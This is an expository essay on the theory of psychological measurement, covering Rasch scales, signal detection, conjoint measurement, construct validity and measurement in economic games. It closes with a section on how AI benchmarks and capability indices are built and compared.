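Every predicted probability is the same as before, so no set of answers could fit one version better than the other. Here are the predictions for a question with b = 0, or D = 1:

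| Ability θ | Ability A | Probability of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 |

Equal differences in θ become equal ratios in A. The steps from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 in θ are the same size, but the corresponding steps in A are 1.72 and 4.67. The A scale should be taken seriously too, because its formula is just as simple and Rasch used a version of it himself.

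The two versions also differ at the low end, as Thomson's two temperature scales do. Someone with no chance of answering any question correctly has a θ of minus infinity and an A of 0, so A has a lowest value and θ does not, although both describe the same people.

These are only two of the possibilities, because we can apply any monotone transformation to the abilities and adjust the formula for P to match. Most of the resulting formulas would be uglier, so it is convenient to avoid them.

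### Which group learned more?

The result of a study can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose two groups of pupils take the same test before and after a course. The proportion of correct answers rises from 0.50 to 0.70 in one group and from 0.80 to 0.93 in the other. Assume that the pupils within each group are alike and the questions are equally difficult.

| | Lower group | Higher group |
|---|---|---|
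| Proportion correct | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| Gain in proportion correct | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Gain in log-odds (θ) | 0.85 | 1.20 |
| Gain in odds (A, with D = 1) | 1.33 | 9.29 |

In raw scores the lower group gained more, but in log-odds the higher group did. The ceiling on raw scores left the higher group little room to improve, but the lack of a ceiling doesn't make log-odds the right scale, because other scales without one give the opposite answer. Statisticians sometimes use ln(−ln(1 − P)), which also runs from minus infinity to infinity, and on that scale the lower group gained 0.55 and the higher group 0.50.

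Pedersen and colleagues describe the same problem in research on memory. People study a list of words either briefly or thoroughly and try to recall it after a short or long delay. In their example, the longer delay reduces recall by 0.30 after little learning and by 0.16 after a lot. The larger drop in recall after little learning doesn't show that memory also fell more. If the recall rates were 0.65 and 0.35 after little learning, and 0.91 and 0.75 after a lot, both drops would be about 1.2 in log-odds. Repeating the experiment would confirm the difference in recall but wouldn't clarify how recall relates to memory.

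Some comparisons do not depend on the scale. If one group rises from 0.50 to 0.93 and another from 0.70 to 0.80, the first gained more on every increasing scale, because its rise includes the whole of the other's. If a course raises one group from 0.50 to 0.70 but lowers another from 0.80 to 0.60, the first group's gain and the second's loss also remain on every increasing scale. Pedersen and colleagues therefore recommend designing experiments so that the effect of interest is not the smallest in the data. In a study with two treatments, for example, an interaction larger than one of the main effects means that one treatment helps in some conditions and harms in others.

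### Tests that hold for any increasing link

The psychologist David Kellen argues in *The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* that uncertainty about the link between concepts and data severely limits the claims psychologists can make. In a 2021 article with the same title, as Padovani recounts, Kellen and three co-authors argued that the choice of link partly determines whether a theory is testable. They proposed looking for structural constraints, which are patterns that a theory predicts for any link, or at least for any increasing link.

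One of their cases was the face-inversion effect. People find faces harder to recognise upside down, and the loss is usually greater than for objects like houses. Many psychologists concluded that the mind handles faces in a special way. But the greater loss in the proportion correct could also arise if a single memory strength determined both the face and object scores, with a differently curved function for each.

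Suppose instead that people recognise 0.70 of faces and 0.60 of houses when they see upright pictures briefly, but 0.65 of faces and 0.68 of houses when they study inverted pictures for longer. The face score falls while the house score rises. If both scores depended on one memory strength through increasing links, they would have to rise or fall together. This pattern would rule out a single strength, whatever the shape of the links, provided that the differences were too large to be due to chance. Testing for such patterns is called *state-trace analysis*.

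It can detect things that correlations miss. In an example from *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, moving one data point reduces the correlation between two questionnaire items only from 0.96 to 0.89, but the items no longer always rise together. A psychologist who looked only at correlations or factor loadings would probably still think one attribute explained both items.

Tests of this kind also exist for questions with right and wrong answers. The *monotone homogeneity model* still assumes that one latent variable explains the answers, but requires only that the chance of a right answer never falls as that variable rises. One testable consequence is that, among people who gave the same answers to some questions, those who do well on another question should not tend to do worse on the rest. Ligtvoet (2022), in *Incomplete Tests of Conditional Association for the Assessment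 of Model Assumptions*, found that the strictest test of this consequence is often impractical, and that the easier substitutes generally lose a lot of information.

### Finding the old word and finding the new one

*Signal detection theory* offers a more detailed example. In a recognition-memory experiment, people study a list of words and later say whether each test word is old or new. According to the theory, every test word feels familiar to some degree, old words more so on average, and people answer "old" when the familiarity exceeds a threshold. Researchers usually assume that familiarity follows a bell curve for each type of word. That assumption fixes the scale of familiarity, because stretching part of the scale would distort the curves.

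Kellen, Winiger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the foundations of signal detection theory in recognition memory*, tested five properties of such models and found strong support for using them. One experiment compared picking out the only old item from a set of new ones with picking out the only new item from a set of old ones. According to the theory, people choose the most familiar item in the first task and the least familiar in the second, and stretching the scale changes neither choice.

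If the two distributions of familiarity are mirror images, such as bell curves of equal width, people should be as good at finding an old item among new ones as at finding a new item among old ones. Otherwise, their performance on the two tasks can differ when there are three or more items. For example, suppose an old item's familiarity is a random number between 0 and 1, and a new item's is the lower of two such numbers. With one item of each type, people choose correctly two-thirds of the time in either task. With three items, they find the old one among two new ones with probability 8/15 (about 0.533), but the new one among two old ones with probability 0.5.

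The experiment found a difference between the two tasks. If the theory's other assumptions hold, this difference rules out bell curves of equal width and any other pair of distributions that an order-preserving change of scale could turn into mirror images of each other.

Researchers often explain the difference by saying that familiarity varies more among old items than among new ones, but this explanation depends on the scale. In the example, the variance is 0.083 for old items and 0.056 for new ones. If we take the logarithm of every familiarity value, the variances become 1.00 and 1.25, so the new items vary more, even though people would make exactly the same choices.

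Meyer-Grant and Klauer (2022), in *Does ROC asymmetry reverse when detecting new stimuli?*, identify a weakness in the test, which assumes that people draw on the same memories when looking for old items as when looking for new ones. Other researchers had doubted this because, at the same rate of false alarms, people detected 64 per cent of old items when looking for old ones but only 54 per cent of new items when looking for new ones. Meyer-Grant and Klauer show that unequal bell curves could explain that gap without any change in memory. But in their own experiment, which allowed for unequal curves, they still found a difference in what people retrieved in the two tasks. Part of the difference that Kellen and colleagues found may therefore come from the tasks themselves.

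Another objection concerns how much ordinary researchers would gain from putting the link first. *Bayes Factors for Mixed Models* agrees that psychologists have unjustly ignored the problem, but says it can recur in a more careful model. Suppose a psychologist models how quickly people recognise words and finds that blurred letters slow the intake of information more in older adults than in adolescents. That comparison depends on the scale for the rate of intake, just as a comparison of raw scores depends on the scale of the scores. The objection is fair for models that claim to measure size. It is weaker against tests that use only order, although those tests answer fewer questions.

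### Could the attribute itself be ordinal?

Asking whether ability is really θ or its exponential assumes that differences in ability have definite sizes. If they do not, neither scale is correct, and the question of which group learned more has no answer. The psychologist Edwin Boring called this worry the "quantity objection" in 1921, but critics had raised it against Fechner decades earlier.

The French mathematician Jules Tannery objected that a growing sensation changes in kind as well as in strength. If an object in your hand keeps getting hotter, the feeling of warmth eventually becomes pain. The German physiologist Johannes von Kries thought it made no sense to call one pain exactly ten times as strong as another. He compared equating two increases in sensation to asking what length equals a second.

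In *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, Larroulet Philippi separates several arguments that Boring and others had conflated. One is that a loud tone does not contain faint tones as a foot contains inches. The same argument would rule out temperature, which is a quantity even though a bath at 40 degrees is not made of two baths at 20. Medieval followers of Aristotle made a similar objection to treating heat as a quantity. Tannery's point that different nerves carry warmth and pain is not decisive either, since one attribute can have several causes. Von Kries's appeal to what we can conceive is harder to refute, but it persuades only those who share the intuition, and Fechner evidently did not.

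The psychologist Joel Michell later criticised psychometrics for assuming that its attributes are quantitative without testing the assumption. The psychometricians Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh replied in 2004 that testing a model like Rasch's also tests this assumption, although only together with others. As Duhem had argued, physicists also have to test their assumptions together. This is a good reply to the charge that psychologists never risk being wrong. But a model might fit poorly because one of the other assumptions is false, and a good fit shows only that a quantitative description works.

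### Conjoint measurement

*Conjoint measurement*, which the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1964, offers a more direct test. It applies when two factors, such as ability and the easiness of a question, jointly affect a result that we can at least rank. Researchers check whether the order of the results is compatible with adding the two factors. They don't have to combine abilities physically, as one can combine weights on a balance.

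It sometimes isn't. Suppose three people have these chances of answering three questions correctly:

| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Ben | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Cara | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The people come in the same order on every question, and the questions in the same order for every person. But Ben does better on the hard question than Ann on the medium one, so Ben's advantage over Ann more than makes up for the difference between those questions. Likewise, Cara does better on the medium question than Ben on the easy one. If the chance of success rose with the sum of ability and easiness, Cara should therefore do better on the hard question than Ann on the easy one, but Cara's chance is 0.60 and Ann's is 0.65. No increasing change of scale could remove this conflict. The numbers violate a condition that measurement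 theorists call *double cancellation*.

A Rasch analysis would still produce ability estimates for Ann, Ben and Cara. A reader commenting on *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology* explains that the method finds the best additive numbers whether or not an additive description is correct, so the checks on fit matter.

If the data pass double cancellation and some further conditions, we can assign abilities on an interval scale, provided we assume that ability and easiness add. But we can also take the exponential of every value and assume that they multiply. The results stay in the same order, so passing the tests does not establish which rule is right. Conjoint measurement can show that a quantitative description is possible, but choosing one still takes a convention or a further theory.

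Günter Trendler, a critic of psychological measurement, doubts that conjoint measurement has any practical use. In an abstract reprinted in *Controversies in the theory of measurement in mathematical psychology*, he argues that we cannot determine the size of a mental attribute without some other quantity to indicate it. If so, ordering alone would not be enough, and conjoint measurement would lose its advantage over the older method of deriving one quantity from others. Another reader there takes Trendler to mean that psychologists also cannot control mental attributes well enough to establish the necessary laws. Holding someone's ability constant while changing everything else is certainly difficult, since people learn and get tired during a test. But a third reader objects that if measurement required identical conditions, physicists couldn't measure anything either. How much control psychologists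 need, and whether they can get it, probably depends on the attribute.

### Michell's stairs and bathtubs

Michell's later argument is about the attributes themselves. He illustrates it with a scale of "functional independence" for elderly people, which lists twelve abilities, from climbing stairs to bowel control, roughly in the order in which people lose them. Someone who can do everything another person can, plus one more thing, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs differs in kind from losing the ability to bathe, and Michell sees nothing common to both losses that one involves more of than the other. He therefore concludes that levels of independence have an order but no distances between them. Psychologists have reported that the Rasch model fits data from this scale, but Michell considers this irrelevant to his argument.

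He thinks the same holds for mental abilities. Hard mathematics problems usually require different knowledge and strategies from easy ones, so the step from easy to medium differs in kind from the step from medium to hard.

Larroulet Philippi answers that if independence is just a set of abilities, it isn't even ordinal. One woman might be able to climb stairs but not bathe alone, while another can bathe alone but not climb stairs. Neither set of abilities includes the other, so neither woman is more independent, nor are they equally independent. The same would be true of two pupils who solve different problems.

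More importantly, many psychologists, unlike Michell, treat an attribute as a hypothetical cause of the answers, so the abilities on the list are only its effects. A cause can be a quantity and still have varied effects, as heat does when it melts butter, boils water and makes mercury expand. Larroulet Philippi concludes that the quantity objection gives optimists no compelling reason to give up, and Michell himself sometimes claims only that his argument makes an ordinal attribute the more plausible option.

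### What the optimists still have to show

Positing a quantity does not make it exist. Some psychologists have relied heavily on the history of thermometry for encouragement. Larroulet Philippi mentions a popular textbook on the Rasch model that refers readers who doubt psychological measurement to Sherry's article on thermoscopes. But Sherry left open whether psychologists should find the comparison encouraging, and the fact that temperature turned out to be a quantity is little evidence that depression is one.

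Larroulet Philippi thinks earthquake measurement is a better model. Early scales rated earthquakes by a mixture of effects, such as panic, falling plaster and cracks in the ground, much as a depression scale combines symptoms. In 1935 the American seismologist Charles Richter posited a single "magnitude" behind the largest movement that a standard instrument records, once other influences are removed. If he was right, instruments in different places should give an earthquake the same magnitude after correction for distance, and the ratio between the movements from two earthquakes should be the same at every distance. Richter at first used only earthquakes in southern California, to keep other influences roughly constant. Later work elsewhere exposed problems with his scale and led to better scales.

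The Lexile programme for measuring reading ability comes close to this. Its developers specify a text's difficulty in advance from its sentence length and word rarity. They can then test whether easy and hard texts give the same estimate of a pupil's ability, and whether the ratio between two pupils' odds of success stays constant across texts. Suppose one pupil has odds of 4 to 1 on an easy text and another has odds of 2 to 1. If the second pupil's odds fall to 1 to 2 on a harder text, the first pupil's should fall to 1 to 1. The corresponding probabilities should fall from 0.80 and 0.67 to 0.50 and 0.33.

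Larroulet Philippi does not claim that the Lexile programme has succeeded. Even if it passed both tests, reading ability could still be either θ or its exponential, because both predict the same odds. To prefer one, psychologists would need a law like the one Thomson had, which connects the attribute to other quantities and is much simpler on one scale. Programmes that could lead to such laws seem rare. The methodologists Larroulet Philippi cites complain that most researchers apply standard statistical models regardless of the subject and do not use the results to improve their theories. If those critics are right, psychologists have so far given little reason to expect their scales to develop as thermometers did.

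## Validating a psychological measure

Whatever scale psychologists choose for test scores, they also need evidence that the scores measure the attribute in the test's name. They call gathering this evidence *validation*.

Validation is easiest when there is an accepted standard. A firm that gives job applicants a wooden-block puzzle can check whether those who solve it later do better work. The firm doesn't need to know what the puzzle measures, because it only wants to predict job performance. A psychologist who claims that a questionnaire measures anxiety has no accepted standard to check it against.

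In the early 1950s a committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" for such cases. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) what evidence could support a claim of this kind, and why an expert's opinion cannot simply replace the missing standard. Suppose a psychologist thinks that patients who count the dots in a drawing are "compulsively rigid", and checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so the rating needs validating as much as the test does.

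### A network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl held that we say what a construct is by stating the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of laws a *nomological network*. Some of these laws connect constructs with one another, such as a law that anxiety weakens concentration. Others connect constructs with things we can observe, such as a law that anxious people's palms sweat when they hear bad news. Psychologists use the network to predict how test scores will relate to other observations, and check the predictions.

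The main example in the paper is an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety, with these results:

| What the psychologist compares with the test scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sweating palms when students hear they have failed an exam | 0.50 |
| Ratings of tenseness by members of the same fraternity | 0.45 |
| Loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks | 0.55 |
| Scores on an existing anxiety questionnaire | 0.68 |
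| Social class, career aims and values | Negligible |

The sweating alone would be weak evidence, because the test might measure academic ambition, and ambitious students might also sweat when they fail. But ambition should be related to career aims, and the test scores are not related to them. The other results come from different situations, and a theory of anxiety can explain all of them.

The theory has to predict roughly how large each correlation should be, because a higher correlation is not always better. Intelligence test scores should rise with age among schoolchildren, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust a question whose answers correlated 0.95 with age, because children of the same age differ in intelligence.

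Correlations can also put bounds on how much of the variation in test scores reflects the construct. The square of the correlation between two measures is the share of variation they have in common. If a creativity test correlates 0.40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success at a practical problem that calls for creativity, perhaps at least 36 per cent is relevant. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 per cent of the reliable variation. The lower bound is less certain, because the test and the problem might have something other than creativity in common.

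When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, as Duhem had said of physics. If people who score high on an anxiety test don't have sweaty palms, a psychologist can discard the test or decide that there are two kinds of anxiety and only one causes sweating. Cronbach and Meehl allowed such changes to the theory but required new data to test them. They warned that a test developer who blames the theory without then using a better one is heading for "delusion".

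Cronbach and Meehl were encouraged that people had come to trust thermometers over touch, and thought intelligence tests had developed similarly. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's test because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 but three teachers called the child stupid, psychologists would try to find out what had misled the teachers. But people stopped relying on touch partly because it gives inconsistent results. To be equally justified in trusting the test over teachers, psychologists would need similar evidence, such as evidence that teachers often disagree with each other and that the test predicts later learning better than they do.

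Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's networks were vague, and that nobody yet knew precisely what anxiety was. They also saw that people who define a construct differently can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggressiveness and another includes hidden hostility, the same result may convince one that a test is valid and the other that it is not. Many researchers don't specify a network at all. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few have followed Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 recommendations, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are.

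### Crossing traits with methods

One reason may be that the network came without a procedure. Trochim explains in *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that the American psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske wanted to give researchers a method they could use. Their paper *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should agree even when the methods differ (*convergent validity*), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely (*discriminant validity*).

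Suppose, for example, that psychologists measure anxiety and anger, each by a questionnaire and by friends' ratings, and find these correlations:

| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Anger, questionnaire | Anxiety, friends | Anger, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.88) | | | |
| Anger, questionnaire | 0.52 | (0.85) | | |
| Anxiety, friends | 0.46 | 0.16 | (0.80) | |
| Anger, friends | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.48 | (0.78) |

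The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure's results are. According to Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, these should be the highest values in the table, as they are here.

The two measures of anxiety correlate at 0.46 and the two measures of anger at 0.44. Different traits measured by different methods correlate at only 0.16 and 0.14, so there is some convergent validity. But anxiety and anger correlate even more strongly, at 0.52 and 0.48, when they are measured by the same method. This may be because some people complain about everything on a questionnaire, and friends rate someone they like favourably on everything.

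We can estimate the size of this effect by assuming that each score is the sum of a part due to the trait, a part due to the method and a part due to chance. We also assume that these parts have the same weight in all four measures, and that the effects of the two methods are unrelated to each other and to the traits. The trait then accounts for about 0.45 of the variation in scores, since this is the average correlation between measures of the same trait. Different traits correlate at 0.15 on average when the methods differ and at 0.50 when they are the same, so the method accounts for 0.50 − 0.15, or 0.35. The correlation between anxiety and anger themselves is 0.15 / 0.45, or about 0.33. Someone who had used only questionnaires would have estimated it at 0.52 or more.

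### Agreement from shared errors

This calculation fails if the methods share errors. People who hide their worries on a questionnaire may also hide them from their friends, which would make both measures too low. The correlation of 0.46 would then partly reflect how open people are about anxiety.

Thermometers that passed Regnault's test could also share errors, but Regnault could vary the glass, the gas and its density, and he knew what he had changed. Two anxiety questionnaires often differ much less than his thermometers did. If one includes "Do you worry a lot?" and the other "Are you often worried?", the agreement between their scores mostly shows that people answer similar questions in similar ways.

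Psychologists may also respond to disagreement between two anxiety questionnaires by deciding that there are two kinds of anxiety, whereas nobody concluded that a bath had two temperatures when two mercury thermometers gave different readings in it. The psychologists may be right, but because they can divide the construct, it is harder to prove anyone wrong by comparing questionnaires.

Even instruments that share no errors can agree perfectly without measuring the same thing. In an example from Pedersen and colleagues, someone builds stacks of identical cubes, measures their heights with a ruler and weighs them on a balance. The two sets of results rise in exact proportion, although one measures height and the other mass. Measuring more stacks of the same cubes would not reveal the difference, but adding lead cubes to a set of wooden ones would, because five lead cubes are as tall as five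 wooden cubes but much heavier. Psychologists need similar cases in which two attributes vary separately, and these are harder to arrange. If the anxious people in a sample are also the sad ones, a questionnaire about sadness will look like a good measure of anxiety.

Shared errors matter for newer measurements too. Economists now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to judge whether newspaper articles express uncertainty about economic policy. Dell and Rambachan (2026) argue in *The Measurement Revolution?* that agreement among several models is weaker evidence that their answers are right than it seems. The models have similar designs, were trained on overlapping collections of text, and were then trained in similar ways to give answers people prefer. On questions with known answers, they tend to make the same mistakes, and more capable models make more similar mistakes.

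Shared errors can increase agreement. Suppose three models each give the wrong yes-or-no label to 10 per cent of articles. If their errors are independent, they agree on 73 per cent of articles and are all wrong on 0.1 per cent. If half of each model's errors fall on the same articles and the rest are independent, they agree on 86 per cent and are all wrong on 5 per cent.

Dell and Rambachan recommend writing down explicit criteria and having careful readers apply them to a random sample of articles. Suppose the models label 30 per cent of all articles as expressing economic uncertainty. In the sample, the models label 32 per cent this way and the readers label 25 per cent. The models overstate the figure by 7 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all articles is 23 per cent. This method works however biased the models are, but it only estimates what the readers would find if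 they applied their criteria to every article. Whether those criteria capture economic uncertainty is again a question of construct validity.

### Does the attribute cause the scores?

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a survey that asks people how many Beach Boys records they have bought. The answers would probably predict arthritis and heart disease, because people who bought many tend to be old. Nobody would call the survey a measure of health, although it might have a stable place in a large network of correlations.

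*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. By this definition, the survey does not measure arthritis, because arthritis does not make people buy Beach Boys records. The definition also implies that the balance measures a cube's weight and the ruler does not, because making the cube heavier without making it taller changes only the balance's reading.

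On this view, correlations still matter as evidence for a claim about causes, but that claim can be false even if the evidence looks good. If compulsive rigidity does not exist, no test of it can be valid, however well the scores fit a theory.

The definition leaves important questions open. A water thermometer meets it above 4 °C even though its degrees are uneven, and a thermometer wrapped in damp cloth meets it even though humidity also affects the readings. To use either instrument well, we need to know its measurement law and what else affects its readings.

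Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a model of differences between people supports causal claims about those differences, but not about what happens within one person. For instance, people who type faster than others often make fewer mistakes, but anyone who speeds up is likely to make more. Likewise, an attribute that explains why one person scores higher than another on an anxiety test may not explain why someone's score changes from week to week.

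Critics can object that Borsboom's definition is about the wrong thing because, as Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." A reading test might support comparisons between schools but not decisions about which pupils have dyslexia, so there is good reason to examine each use separately. But Borsboom's question still matters, because an inference about a pupil's reading ability depends on whether reading ability affects the score.

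### Police line-ups

A score may respond to both the intended attribute and something else, and this can have practical consequences. A witness in a side-by-side line-up sees the suspect and several other people together, while a witness in a sequential line-up sees them one at a time. For several decades, researchers compared the two procedures by their "probative value", roughly how strongly an identification indicates guilt. According to Pedersen and colleagues, many of these studies favoured sequential line-ups, and their findings shaped guidelines from the US Department of Justice. By 2013, a third of American police precincts used the sequential procedure.

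A common index of probative value divides the rate at which witnesses identify guilty suspects by the rate at which they identify innocent ones. The trouble is that this ratio usually rises when witnesses become more reluctant to choose anyone, even if they remember the culprit no better. Some invented figures show how this could mislead:

| Line-up | Guilty suspects identified, per 1,000 | Innocent suspects identified, per 1,000 | Ratio |
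|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 691 | 159 | 4.3 |
| Sequential | 345 | 55 | 6.3 |
| Side by side, more cautious witnesses | 460 | 55 | 8.4 |

The figures come from a simple signal detection model, like the one for remembered words. In the model, guilty and innocent suspects differ more in familiarity when witnesses see everyone together, so the side-by-side procedure separates them better. The sequential procedure still has the higher ratio in the first two rows because its witnesses demand more familiarity before choosing. In the last row, witnesses at a side-by-side line-up demand just as much familiarity.

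Signal detection theory distinguishes between a witness's ability to tell guilty suspects from innocent ones and the witness's willingness to pick someone from a line-up. When researchers applied its measures to real line-ups, the results overturned the claim that sequential line-ups were superior.

In the table, the sequential procedure leads to far fewer false identifications than the ordinary side-by-side one. The police could protect innocent people equally well by accepting only confident identifications from side-by-side line-ups, and they would identify 460 guilty suspects instead of 345. Side-by-side line-ups used this way are therefore better even if protecting innocent people matters most. This comparison uses only observed rates, so it holds whatever scale we choose for familiarity.

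### Games as social thermometers

Everyone in the line-up research at least agreed that a good procedure should separate guilty suspects from innocent ones, but researchers who use economic games often don't agree on what they want to measure. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the *dictator game*, the second player cannot reject the offer.

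Economists first used the ultimatum game to study bargaining, but many social scientists now treat it and the dictator game as measures of altruism, fairness or sensitivity to social norms. The philosopher Francesco Guala compared the ultimatum game to a portable thermometer, because researchers can use the same standard procedure in different places and compare the results. Jiménez-Buedo (2026) argues in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* that the analogy fails.

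The best-known case is a study by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in which the Machiguenga people of the Peruvian Amazon played the ultimatum game. Players in Los Angeles typically offered close to half the money. The Machiguenga often offered as little as a fifth, and the other player almost never refused. If the game measures sensitivity to norms, the Machiguenga would seem to be less sensitive to them, a conclusion Jiménez-Buedo considers nonsensical. Henrich's interviews and fieldwork suggest a better explanation, which is that the game meant something different to the Machiguenga even though the rules were the same. They saw it as fun, and they regarded a low offer as bad luck in the draw for roles, not as an insult.

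The dictator game has a similar problem even within one society. Researchers often call the amount that players give "generosity", but players give less when they can hide their choice, and often take money from the other person when the rules allow it. Some researchers concluded that players mainly want to avoid looking mean, and others that they do what they think the experimenter expects. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber asked people what behaviour would be appropriate in two versions of the game, and found that players' choices in both followed these beliefs. Jiménez-Buedo points out that the study measured norms with a questionnaire, and that the game showed only whether people followed them. Other researchers used the dictator game to detect ethnic bias in postwar Bosnia.

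The economists Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr maintained that such games can measure social preferences whichever model of those preferences is right. Others might defend the games as an early stage of measurement, like the first thermoscopes, that could lead to a clear concept of social preferences. Jiménez-Buedo accepts that some circularity is normal at the start. But Chang's iteration requires revising the concept as well as the instrument, and researchers have run huge numbers of these experiments while doing little work on the concept.

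A defender could also treat the Machiguenga's different understanding of the game as a disturbing influence, like the cool mercury in a thermometer's stem, and try to correct for it. That would be reasonable if researchers could say what they were trying to measure. The Royal Society's committee knew it wanted the temperature of the water, but nobody has specified what attribute of the two societies would remain once both understood the game in the same way.

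The games are still useful for testing hypotheses. In one experiment, players gave more when they could see a picture of eyes. This is evidence that the picture changed their behaviour, regardless of what the donations measure.

### Concepts too loose for one number

More theoretical work might not always produce a single attribute to measure. Bradburn, Cartwright and Fuller (2016), in *A Theory of Measurement*, distinguish precise concepts, such as age, from loose ones, such as health, poverty and disability. They call the loose ones *Ballung* concepts, after a German word for a crowded urban area with no clear edge. Members of such a category resemble one another in various ways, but there is no set of features that they all share. If people live longer in one country but have fewer disabilities in another, there may be no fact about which country is healthier.

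Researchers can handle a loose concept by picking out one precise part of it, by reporting a table of indicators, or by combining the indicators into an index. A table keeps more of the concept's meaning, but researchers often cannot rank the cases without an index, which requires someone to choose how much weight each indicator gets.

A widely used depression scale can give misleading scores because it allots up to 4 points for suicidal behaviour, 6 for insomnia and 4 for fidgeting. A patient who has attempted suicide might score the same on these items as one who is not suicidal but sleeps badly and fidgets. A drug that merely sedated people could improve their scores. Similarly, in a large diabetes trial, intensive control of blood sugar reduced a combined index of bad outcomes, including death and heart attacks, by 12 per cent, but most of the improvement came from fewer referrals for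 laser eye treatment.

Some loose concepts also involve values. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova has argued that a measure of well-being depends on a judgement about what makes a life go well. Correlations can show that income, health and cheerfulness tend to rise together, but not how much each should count towards well-being.

Some vague concepts can still become precise. Bradburn and colleagues note that temperature also had a rough definition at first. They add that an index can become a precise concept in its own right if it is part of laws that predict well. They advise distinguishing a table of results that reflects uncertainty about one true value from a table that is needed because there is no such value.

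The Apgar score for newborn babies is useful without clearly measuring any one quantity. In the early 1950s the American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar began giving babies 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs, including pulse, breathing and colour. Jackson (2025) explains in *The Apgar score and race* that Apgar wanted to compare methods of anaesthesia. After caesarean births, babies averaged 8.0 if their mothers had received spinal anaesthesia and 5.0 if general. The score turned out to predict deaths better than blood tests did, and doctors kept it rather than linking it ever more closely to a chemical measure of lack of oxygen, as one might have expected. Professional guidelines, meanwhile, warned against using it to diagnose oxygen loss in individual babies.

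Jackson's case also shows how hard it can be to find an independent check. In the United States, Black babies die at about twice the rate of white babies, so equal scores in the two groups might mean the score is biased. Comparing scores with later deaths does not show whether it is, because deaths also depend on how well hospitals treat each group. Jackson therefore thinks validation has to continue where doctors use the score and should cover the decisions they base on it.

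### Statistics and measurement

The psychologist Jana Uher argues more generally, in *Statistics is not measurement*, that statistical methods cannot show how numbers connect with anything in a person's mind, because they find patterns in data whatever the data represent. Uher thinks genuine measurement needs a documented chain from the result to the quantity in the object, and another from the result to a known reference such as the kilogram. Both chains exist when we weigh apples. The price a shop gives them is useful and follows rules, but it is not a property of the apples themselves. Uher thinks psychological scores are more like prices. They have no units, and they get their meaning from comparisons with other people's scores.

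The criticism is fair of anyone who treats a well-fitting statistical model as proof of measurement. But psychology may not have to meet Uher's full standard before it can learn anything, since early thermometers did not meet it either.

*Heating up the measurement debate* (2016), by Laura Bringmann and Markus Eronen, draws this kind of lesson from thermometry. They recommend that psychologists study the causal mechanisms behind their measurements and check whether different methods give the same results. They also argue that good science can start from relatively bad measurements, and that its success in explaining things can later help justify those measurements. Uher names Eronen among those who propose widening the definition of measurement for psychology, and objects that a shared word would hide real differences between the sciences.

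One can accept Uher's strict use of the word and still follow Bringmann and Eronen's advice. The most demanding part of that advice is probably their recommendation about mechanisms. Physicists could explain why mercury rises in a tube and why the glass affects the reading. Uher points out that psychologists have used rating scales for about a century but have hardly studied how people arrive at their answers.

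## Scores for the capabilities of AI models

Developers measure the capabilities of AI models much as psychologists measure ability, by setting tasks and counting successes. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as a few hundred science questions and an answer key. The score is an indicator, and the capability people infer from it, such as scientific reasoning, is a construct.

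Most benchmarks are useful only for a few years, and some only for months. Once the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark is *saturated* and no longer separates them. A very hard new benchmark has the opposite fault, because nearly every older model scores close to zero on it. Anyone who wants to compare models across several years therefore has to combine benchmarks or find some other scale. The main methods make different assumptions:

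| Method | Indicator | Assumed function | What anchors the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted index | Score on each benchmark | A weighted average | Zero and full marks on the chosen benchmarks |
| Latent-variable index | Score on each benchmark | An S-shaped curve for each benchmark | A reference benchmark, and models that took several benchmarks |
| Time horizon | Success or failure on timed tasks | An S-shaped curve in the logarithm of human time | The time skilled people need |
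| Population level | Success or failure on rated tasks | The logarithm of the share of people who would succeed | The world's population |

### A gap of 21 points

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 on its Intelligence Index and Meta's Muse Wonder at 44. The index is a weighted combination of benchmark scores, so the 21-point gap means that Claude did better on that mixture of tasks under the firm's test conditions. The comparison can help someone choose a model for similar tasks.

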